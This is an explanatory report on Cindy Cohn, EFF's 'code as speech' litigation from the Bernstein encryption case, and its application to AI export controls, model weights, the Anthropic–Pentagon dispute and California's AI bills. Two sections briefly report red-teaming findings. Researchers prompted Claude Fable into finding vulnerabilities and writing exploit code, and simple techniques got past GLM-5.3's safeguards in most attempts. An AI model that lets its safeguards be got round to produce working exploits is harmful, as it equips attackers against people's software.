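# Cindy Cohn and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on AI regulation and openness

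## Cindy Cohn, EFF and the Bernstein encryption case

Cindy Cohn is an American civil-liberties lawyer who led the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group based in San Francisco, from 2015 to 2026. Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, started EFF in July 1990 with the programmer John Gilmore and the Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow, according to Thomson's *Exclusive interview with Cindy Cohn*. The group sues governments and companies, advises lawmakers and builds privacy software. Its work now includes artificial intelligence (AI).

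Cohn and EFF's legal arguments about AI go back to Bernstein v. Department of Justice, a case she took on in the 1990s. She argued that writing and publishing software is expression, so the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects it. This argument is known as "code as speech". The central issue in the case was prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone may publish something. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional, and the government has to overcome that presumption.

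### Cohn's career and EFF's staff

Cohn met Gilmore in 1990, when he came to her housewarming party in San Francisco with a group of hackers. In 1993 he asked her to represent a student who wanted to put computer code on the internet and risked prison as an arms dealer if he did. Cohn told Hendrix (2026) in *Cindy Cohn on How to Sustain the Fight Against Authoritarianism* that she asked whether the code blew things up, and Gilmore answered that it kept things secret. Cohn, then a junior lawyer at a small firm in San Mateo, persuaded the firm to let her take the case for free.

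Cohn joined EFF in 2000 as legal director and general counsel, and became executive director in April 2015. EFF had a staff of about 60 and a yearly budget of almost $9 million when it chose her for the post, according to eWeek's *Cindy Cohn to Take the Helm of EFF Digital Rights Group*. The staff had grown to 125 by September 2025, when EFF announced that she would step down. At the time, she also co-hosted EFF's podcast, *How to Fix the Internet*, which was near the end of its sixth season.

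Nicole Ozer, who had spent two decades running the technology programme of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, succeeded Cohn on June 1, 2026, the date EFF had set when it announced her appointment. EFF wrote in its welcome post for Ozer that Cohn would leave "later this month", and Cohn wrote a farewell post on her last day, in June. EFF statements published from June 1 onward appeared under Ozer's leadership, not Cohn's.

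Even an EFF position from before that date is not necessarily something Cohn wrote or said. EFF's lawyers bring cases and file amicus briefs (written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case), its activists run campaigns, and its technologists write software and examine how systems work. Staff members write most of the policy positions. Posts on EFF's Deeplinks blog carry their authors' names, and *Building Our Future Together* (Ozer, 2026) is one example. Cohn's own views are easiest to find in her interviews, signed posts and memoir.

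### What Bernstein wanted to publish

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in two short C programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. He later added instructions in English that restated the programs almost line by line.

Snuffle was partly a political joke. US rules restricted the export of encryption software but not of one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-size output that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because a programmer could build an encryption system out of almost any hash function, and Snuffle showed how. The code ran to fewer than four printed pages and omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything as written.

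In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether the rules covered his work. Officials answered that Snuffle was a defense article on the United States Munitions List, the government's list of weapons and military goods that require an export licence. The list then included all cryptographic systems and software, alongside tanks and missiles. The government restricted encryption exports because American agencies read foreign communications. A State Department official told the court that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets keep their messages from the United States. At first the department said that even the academic paper needed a licence, but it dropped that claim in June 1995, four months after Bernstein had sued.

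Export controls on encryption also restricted publication within the United States, because of how the government defined "export". An export control bars sending a product, software or knowledge to foreigners without a government licence. Under the later version of the rules, as described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), posting code on a website counted as export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. Anyone who wanted to publish encryption code online in the ordinary way therefore needed permission first. A printed book containing the same code needed none, a contrast that the court called "intriguing if somewhat baffling".

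Applicants could not know in advance what would qualify for a licence, because officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, and the rules gave no narrower test. Officials had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could appeal to the agency, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but not to a court. Cohn told Hendrix that in practice the government was not giving licences to people like Bernstein at all.

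### What the courts held

Bernstein filed suit in February 1995, and District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for him three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss the case and held that source code is speech for First Amendment purposes, the first such ruling according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In December 1996 she found the State Department's licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint. By then President Clinton had ordered the transfer of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules in late December, so Bernstein had to amend his complaint to challenge them. Patel struck down those rules too in August 1997 and barred the government from enforcing them against him, though she suspended that order during the government's appeal.

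Cohn argued the appeal in December 1997 before three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On May 6, 1999, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, they ruled two to one in Bernstein's favour. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion.

Fletcher first asked whether Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing scheme without having applied for a licence and been refused. Precedent allowed this if the scheme gave officials very wide discretion and was closely enough tied to expression. The text of the rules plainly gave officials that discretion. On expression, Fletcher relied on Bernstein's unrebutted evidence from cryptographers and programmers that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can run a machine, and that the rules targeted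 only this function. Fletcher rejected the idea that even a little "direct functionality" cancels constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not give the government power to license speech.

The panel then asked whether the scheme had the safeguards that can make a licensing rule constitutional. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court had required that any restraint be brief, that a court review it promptly, and that the censor bear the burden of going to court. The encryption rules failed the first two requirements, and the panel did not need to decide whether they met the third.

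Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive. The panel gave no view on whether the doctrine covers object code, the machine-readable form that a compiler produces from source code. That gap matters for open-weight AI models, whose trained numerical parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify, because weights are not text that a person writes for other people to read. The government had also never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. Courts have not ruled out prior restraint on that ground, so the case offers little guidance on code whose release officials call an imminent danger.

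Judge Myron Bright gave Fletcher's majority opinion only qualified support. He accepted the dissenting judge's point that source code also controls computers and, in that role, has no First Amendment protection, and he thought the Supreme Court might want to take the case. The dissenter, Judge T.G. Nelson, agreed that Bernstein himself used code to convey ideas. But he thought most people who export encryption code want to encrypt things, which makes the export closer to conduct than to speech. He would have sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to him, which would have left them in place for everyone else. People still disagree about whether to judge software by what its author is saying or by what most users do with it.

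### How the case ended

The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. On September 30, 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to have a larger group of judges rehear the case. The court's order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), also withdrew the panel opinion.

The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules again. A regulation dated January 14, 2000 let people export publicly available encryption source code without prior review, provided they did not charge a licence fee or royalty for products that others built with it (Federal Register, 2000). They only had to tell the Commerce Department where the code was on the internet (EFF, 2000). That April, the appeals court sent the case back to Patel.

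Bernstein thought the new rules were still too burdensome and continued his lawsuit. At a hearing in October 2002, Justice Department lawyer Tony Coppolino told Patel that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules and did not want researchers to email it each time they altered an algorithm. In July 2003, Patel dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer faced a real threat of enforcement, without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quoted her assurance that he could return if a "concrete threat of enforcement" appeared, and promised to do so. According to a report on the Information Security News mailing list, his lawyers complained that the government had kept changing the regulations to derail the case.

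Bernstein is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court opinion was withdrawn, so it binds no court, although lawyers can still borrow its reasoning. Patel's rulings remain, but one district judge's decision does not bind another. No court ruled on the rules that replaced the licence. Still, the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* describes Patel's 1997 decision as the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment, and companies have relied on the litigation since. Apple cited it when the FBI demanded that the company unlock the iPhone of the San Bernardino attacker. Cohn saw this as a vindication, according to TWiT, a technology podcast network.

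Cohn told Hendrix that the encryption victory was "as close to a clean win as we had", which describes the change in the rules well. People who publish free encryption code no longer wait for a licence. Cohn said in the same interview that exporters still have to email the government, but Barnes Richardson's *BIS Eases Encryption Reporting and Self-Classification Requirements* (2021) reports that the Commerce Department dropped that requirement in March 2021 for public source code that uses standard cryptography. She also said that the courts found the regulations unconstitutional and the government then backed down. That order of events is accurate, but her account leaves out the withdrawal. It is also hard to say how much of the retreat the lawsuit caused, and Cohn herself gives part of the credit to the programmers and activists who campaigned alongside it.

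### The memoir and the less clean cases

Cohn recounts the case in the first part of her memoir, *Privacy's Defender*, which MIT Press published on March 10, 2026. The second part covers Hepting and Jewel, EFF's two lawsuits over spying by the National Security Agency (NSA), and the third covers national security letters, FBI demands for customer data that came with gag orders. Throughout the book, Cohn asks whether people can still have private conversations if they live their lives online. She starts from the view that privacy is a check on the power of governments and companies, and that people who have done nothing wrong need it too. Her friend Micah Lee describes the book as both a memoir and a legal history in *Read Cindy Cohn's new book, Privacy's Defender*.

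Cohn claims less success for the later fights than for Bernstein. In January 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, came to EFF's office with documents showing how the company had connected its network to a secret NSA room. EFF later sued over three programmes: tapping of the internet's main cables, bulk collection of internet metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where), and the same for telephone calls. Congress then gave the telephone companies immunity for what they had already done. Cohn had wanted the programmes "stopped cold", but told Hendrix "We chipped away", citing a larger role for the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance and more oversight by Congress, if Congress chooses to use it. The encryption win also looked less complete after 2013, when Edward Snowden's documents revealed that the government had gone to technology companies for back doors into encryption.

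A review for the RSA Conference, a security-industry event, objects that Cohn's memoir does not deal with situations in which privacy might legitimately come second, such as criminal investigations or national security. This leaves a gap for readers who want to know how she would settle a hard case, but it is less of a fault in a memoir by an advocate who spent those years arguing one side.

### Cohn's view of AI

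Cohn mostly discusses AI in connection with surveillance. She told Hendrix that after the attacks of September 11, the NSA used metadata for "contact chaining". Analysts collected a suspect's contacts, then the contacts' contacts, then went one step further. Three steps were enough to draw in everyone who had phoned the same pizza parlour as a terrorist. She called this rudimentary compared with what governments can now do with AI and the same kind of data. In her farewell post for EFF, she wrote that AI is "supercharging problems we've fought against for years", just after a list that included data brokers and licence-plate readers. In both places, the danger she describes comes from the people and institutions that use AI, and she does not raise the separate worry that a very capable system might cause harm on its own.

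In a September 2025 interview with WIRED, Cohn rejected both the hype about AI and the belief that it will spoil everything. In Plutopia News Network's *Cindy Cohn*, a 2026 conversation about her memoir, she said that technology always has both good and bad effects, and that blunt regulation of the internet cannot simply solve social problems. She said part of EFF's job is to "stress test" proposed solutions by checking whether a rule that sounds protective would damage free expression or privacy, or hurt the vulnerable people it is supposed to help.

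## Court arguments about speech, open models and access to AI

A court ruling on an AI law decides whether the government may impose it, not whether it would make anyone safer. Judges strike down useful rules that officials drafted badly, and they uphold pointless ones. So EFF could be right that the First Amendment protects AI models even if unrestricted models did a great deal of harm, and evidence about that harm has to come from testing the models.

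### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was meant for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and repair security flaws in a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.

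EFF, by then led by Ozer, criticized the controls in an essay that month. It compared them with the encryption rules of the 1990s and argued that officials were again restricting a software tool without clear and fair standards. It also objected that the government had singled out one company. Other models with similar cyber abilities faced only a voluntary scheme, in which the government encouraged developers to submit models for testing 30 days before release. But EFF conceded that the cyber risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", as long as the rules were rational and evenhanded.

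The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique that had alarmed officials. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

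The dispute ended in negotiation, so there was no ruling on EFF's comparison with encryption. Anthropic sided with EFF on its narrower complaint about unequal treatment, asking for strong regulation that would apply equally to all developers of the most capable models.

### Were rivals closing the gap?

EFF claimed that Mythos was at most a modest improvement on existing technology and that "others are already closing the gap". If so, controls on one company's models would not protect anyone for long.

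The incident behind the controls supports EFF's argument. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

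"Modest improvement" is harder to defend, because Anthropic wrote in the same post that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models for cyber skills since 2023, counted the April 2026 releases of Mythos Preview (an earlier version of Mythos 5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen.

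Open-weight models are the rivals that matter most for export controls, because no government can recall a file that people have already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested such models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

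Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the same ability in Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, then found that the model scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in early December.

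EFF was right that rivals would catch up with any given model, but the lead has not disappeared. A six-month lead is long enough to be useful. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. The June controls wasted some of that time, because defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and the government took two weeks to restore it for a set of US organisations. EFF had cited an open letter from security experts that made much the same complaint.

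The same evidence creates a problem for EFF when the model is open. A late-October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that month as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, treats the spread of such models as a reason to stop arguing about Mythos, but a government could equally treat it as a reason to restrict the release of weights.

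### Are model weights speech?

The encryption analogy fits the June controls loosely, because Bernstein wanted to post his own code publicly, while Anthropic kept its weights private and sold access to a service. EFF addressed this difference by arguing that free expression requires access to tools such as language models, but the Bernstein rulings concerned a scientist's right to publish and did not establish a right to use a company's product.

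Releasing open weights is closer to what Bernstein did, since it means putting a file online for anyone to copy. But Judge Fletcher's reasoning depended on people reading code. Weights are billions of numbers that a training program adjusts automatically, and even the developers cannot read a model's ideas from them.

Courts have also let the government regulate readable code based on what it does. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech. But it held that Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not its ideas, so the law had to pass only a moderate test, which required it to serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The court upheld the law, and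 Corley had to take the program down.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein went further in a 2024 Lawfare essay, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that source code is protected because people use it to communicate with each other, while someone who shares weights is mostly handing over a working machine. *Untangling AI Openness*, which he later wrote with Nobel and Sharma, questions the software analogy on policy grounds as well. It divides an AI system into eight components, including computing power, training data and the people who build it, and argues that each can be more or less open. It also points out that governments in the past tried to ban only narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption and DVD-unlocking tools, whereas some recent proposals would have made it impossible to release certain advanced models openly.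 That contrast helps both sides, because it makes the old cases a poor guide and makes the proposed restrictions look unusually broad.

Defenders of open weights can reasonably reply that people choose the training data and which behaviour to reward, so a finished model reflects human judgement even though no human wrote the weights. They can also point out that some researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study them, which is close to what Bernstein's witnesses described. Neither reply overcomes Corley, because the court in that case upheld a restriction on a program even though it was speech.

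EFF would have a stronger case arguing about how well a restriction serves its purpose and how officials apply it. Under the Corley test, a court asks what a restriction achieves, and evidence that equally capable models are already online would count against the restriction. A licensing scheme that leaves everything to officials' discretion is also open to the objection that succeeded in Bernstein, if a court accepts that releasing weights is closely enough tied to expression.

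### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raised a related argument in court. The company's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The label would have kept government contractors from using Anthropic's products in their government work.

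EFF joined a brief supporting Anthropic while Cohn was still executive director. EFF (2026) argued in a blog post that building a language model involves many expressive choices, so an order to remove its guardrails compels the company to express something different. It also argued that the "supply chain risk" label was a punishment for what Amodei had said. On March 26, District Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure while a case continues. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) reports that she called the government's reading of the law "Orwellian".

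In June, after Ozer had taken over, EFF signed a second brief with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) sets out both arguments at length. The first starts from how Anthropic trains Claude to judge its own answers against a written set of principles. The signers compare those principles to the choices of a newspaper editor. They rely on Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated the way platforms select and arrange posts as protected expression. On this view, the government cannot order a company to strip out safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print.

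The second argument applies even if Claude is not expressive. Officials may not punish someone for protected speech, and a plaintiff wins by showing that they would not have acted without that motive. Here the officials had stated the motive themselves. Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "ideological whims" and promised a "more patriotic" replacement, and in a memorandum justifying the label, the Pentagon faulted the company for airing the dispute in public.

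Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 without a trial. She found unlawful retaliation, a denial of due process and a breach of administrative law, and permanently blocked the label. MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon can still lawfully choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin observed that the department kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a security risk. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

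EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) acknowledges that Lin did not decide the first argument, that a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves speech. She did not need to, because Amodei's public statements were speech under any theory. The decision is good authority against punishing critics, but it adds little to the case for treating models as speech.

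### What the argument would mean for safety rules

If a company's safeguards are its own expression, a law requiring safeguards could be challenged on the same grounds as an order to remove them. The June brief comes close to making this point when it supports its first argument by quoting the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote that making companies train models on prescribed principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech". A developer could cite that sentence against a law requiring models to refuse help with biological weapons.

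A court could still uphold such a law. The signers argue for strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, and they cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010) to show that this standard applies even to national security laws. But in that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, so a narrow rule against assisting mass-casualty attacks might well survive too. Rules that require a developer to protect its model weights from theft hardly affect expression. Reporting requirements are more open to challenge. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), which the brief also cites, a federal appeals court sided with a platform that objected to describing its moderation policies to the state of California.

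Judges could avoid much of this by treating safeguards as product features, much as the Corley court looked past the DVD program's text to its function. That would make safety rules easier to defend, but it would also weaken EFF's first argument against the Pentagon, since picking missile targets is quite unlike editing a newspaper. EFF accepts in its June essay that limited rules may be justified, but neither the essay nor the brief explains how to tell a permissible safety mandate from compelled speech. A company fighting a safety law would exploit that gap, and so would a future administration that wanted to prescribe a model's values.

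### Cohn on open-weight models

According to the written summary of *Privacy Is the New Counterculture* (2026), an April interview on the Crazy Wisdom Podcast, Cohn regards open weights as fundamentally different from traditional open-source software because training a large model takes so much capital. Volunteers who can write an operating system still cannot pay for a leading AI model. She reportedly suggested compulsory licensing as one way to widen access, similar to the system for cover songs. Under US copyright law, anyone may record a new version of a published song by paying a set fee, and the songwriter cannot refuse. She also praised Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used to spy on Americans.

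This argument is more economic than "code as speech", and it covers a problem the speech argument doesn't address. A right to publish weights doesn't help if the few companies that can afford to train the best models keep them private. Open weights are also useful in practice. AISI notes that people can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to the provider, and that no company can change or withdraw it later. These are large advantages for someone like Cohn, who has spent her career on privacy.

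Applying the cover-song rule to AI would be awkward, though. A published song is already public, while an AI company would have to hand over secret weights that it could never get back. Licensees could then remove the safeguards, including the ban on surveillance that Cohn praised. A company forced to license its model could also use arguments from the briefs EFF signed to claim that the government was making it release an altered version of its own expression. A licence for supervised access to a hosted model would avoid the worst of these problems, but it would lack the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive. Chinese companies already give away models a few months behind the best, so the case for compulsory licensing depends on how much that lag matters and whether the free releases continue.

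### Research, age checks, deepfakes and liability

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that Corley broke, forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. EFF represented the cryptographer Matthew Green in a lawsuit arguing that this process amounts to licensing speech, but a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the broad challenge in August 2024. That October the Librarian also refused an exemption for researchers who probe generative AI for bias and other harmful output, reasonably concluding that their main obstacles were companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not remove. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

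Age-verification laws require websites or apps to check their users' ages. EFF objects that adults must then identify themselves to read lawful material, which ends anonymity and creates stores of sensitive data that thieves could target. Supporters answer that shops already check identity cards for adult magazines. The Supreme Court largely sided with supporters in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), which upheld a Texas law covering sites with a large share of sexual content. According to the podcast's summary, Cohn worries that such laws make fully open tools practically impossible to maintain. For example, California's AB 1043, a 2025 law, requires makers of operating systems to ask for a user's age at set-up and pass an age bracket to apps, starting in January 2027, but anyone can delete that step from software they are free to modify.

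The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. EFF argues that its takedown rules would push platforms to filter out parody and commentary, and that holding software makers liable would threaten general-purpose tools. The bill does exempt parody and news. Without a federal law, performers depend on differing state laws when someone clones their voice. Congress has already passed a law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. EFF opposed that law too, because it has few safeguards against false requests.

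Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. EFF has long defended it, arguing that services would otherwise delete lawful speech to avoid being sued. That reasoning is weaker for a chatbot, because the law covers only information from "another" provider and the company's own model generates the answer. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the company relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

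## Predictions about AI bills and who would bear their cost

When EFF's staff write to a legislature about a bill, they predict how companies, officials and users would behave if it became law. Nobody can test the prediction directly if the bill fails, and legislators may rewrite the bill so heavily that a fair criticism is out of date within months.

The main example is SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024. It covered frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and aimed to stop them from causing catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. EFF feared the bill would entrench incumbents, because large established firms could afford to comply and newcomers could not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that provides a partial test of EFF's forecast.

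### EFF's letter on SB 1047

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) took a "support if amended" position on the bill in a March 26 letter to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Hayley Tsukayama, its associate director of legislative activism, signed the letter, so this is an EFF position from Cohn's time and not Cohn's own statement. EFF said that risk assessment by developers "should be standard". But it wanted the legislature to refocus the bill on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. That change would have meant dropping most of the safety rules, so in practice EFF's position was closer to opposition than the label suggests.

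Tsukayama's first complaint was that the bill's terms were vague. The bill counted "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a safety incident if no user had requested it, but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". The list of dangerous capabilities ended with a catch-all for other threats of "comparable severity", and she asked who would decide what was comparable, and by what measure.

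She quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on phishing to show how hard it is to build a "safe" model. A phishing email looks like any other email, and the harmful part is usually the page it links to, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. The point is sound, but it has little to do with a bill about mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million.

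EFF also objected to the bill's criminal penalties. Developers could escape many of the bill's duties by certifying in advance, under penalty of perjury, that a model would be safe. EFF warned that they could face prosecution if they turned out to be wrong. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. But perjury normally requires a deliberate lie, so EFF overstated the risk to a developer who tested carefully and reported honestly. Some risk remained, because California law treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as a knowing falsehood.

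Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and give them to the state on request. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down. EFF argued that the bill left unclear how officials could demand records or a shutdown, so the state might switch off models that people were using lawfully. The worry about shutdowns was reasonable, but the threat to privacy was smaller than it sounds because very few customers rent that much computing power.

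EFF supported CalCompute as a counterweight to private companies, on the condition that California fully fund it and keep it free of secret deals with the companies it was meant to compete with.

### What the legislature changed

In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) replied to the bill's critics that the requirements were "not onerous", because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The committee also removed the advance safety declaration, agreeing with the California Chamber of Commerce that developers could not sensibly vouch for a model that did not exist yet. Developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so they would not need to build a kill switch into a model that other people download.

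Wiener made further changes in August, as the bill texts on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. The table follows EFF's objections up to the law Newsom eventually signed.

| EFF's objection in March 2024 | SB 1047 when it reached Newsom | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended definition of harm | Kept the "comparable severity" clause | Closed list of harms |
| Criminal penalties for wrong safety predictions | Statement of compliance instead of a perjury certificate | Civil penalties up to $1 million, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
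| Identity checks on cluster customers | Kept | None |
| Shutdown requirements | Kept | None |
| Too little focus on CalCompute | A group to plan the cluster, if the state funds it | The same |

EFF's position did not change in the first three months. Committee staff still listed it under "support if amended" for the July 2 hearing. It is unclear whether EFF changed its position after the August amendments, so it would be wrong to count it as a supporter or an opponent of the final bill.

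Anthropic had also taken a "support if amended" position, and it had more influence. Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that legislators had amended the bill at the company's suggestion. Anthropic's chief executive then told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). EFF had asked for safeguards against industry capture, and a leading developer helping to write the rules for its own market is a fair example of what it feared. But the same amendments also removed the perjury clause that EFF disliked.

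### Would the bill have entrenched the largest companies?

The $100 million floor is a good answer to the simplest version of EFF's fear, because a startup that could not spend that much on training would have had no duties under the bill. But the earlier text that EFF criticised had no dollar floor and also covered cheaper models if they performed as well as the largest ones, so EFF's concern was more plausible in March than it looked by June.

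The floor does not address an indirect cost, which the committee's analysis helps to explain. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on new data. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuned copies unless the person fine-tuning the model used at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations, almost a third of the 10^26 that brought a new model under the bill. The committee's staff doubted that developers could guarantee safety across such a range. They cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, about 65 million times fewer.

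A company can watch for misuse if it sells access to its model, but not if it publishes the weights. If the bill had led a company to stop publishing its weights, small firms and researchers would have lost a free model to build on, even though the bill placed no duties on them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or distribute open software and models, warned Wiener in August that the bill could harm the open-source community. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) repeated the warning after the amendments. The potential loss of free models is a better argument that the bill would have entrenched incumbents than compliance costs are, but EFF only hinted at it when it wrote that developers cannot control what people do with released models.

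Newsom, by contrast, objected in his veto that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A law that followed his advice would reach more small developers, so EFF's fear would apply to it more strongly.

### SB 53 as a check on the forecast

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish information about them and report serious incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of these developers, only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A smaller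 developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents but has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Anthropic supported SB 53, along with labour, civil-society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. The committee did not single out EFF, and EFF's position on the bill is unclear.

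There is no good evidence yet on how SB 53 has affected small or open developers. Its direct cost to them should be low, since a developer can meet the publication duty with the kind of model card that many already release. But a low cost would be weak evidence about whether EFF was right in 2024, because SB 53 leaves out most of what EFF had criticised. With SB 53, legislators regulated frontier models without perjury certificates, customer records or shutdown orders, which supports EFF's complaints about drafting.

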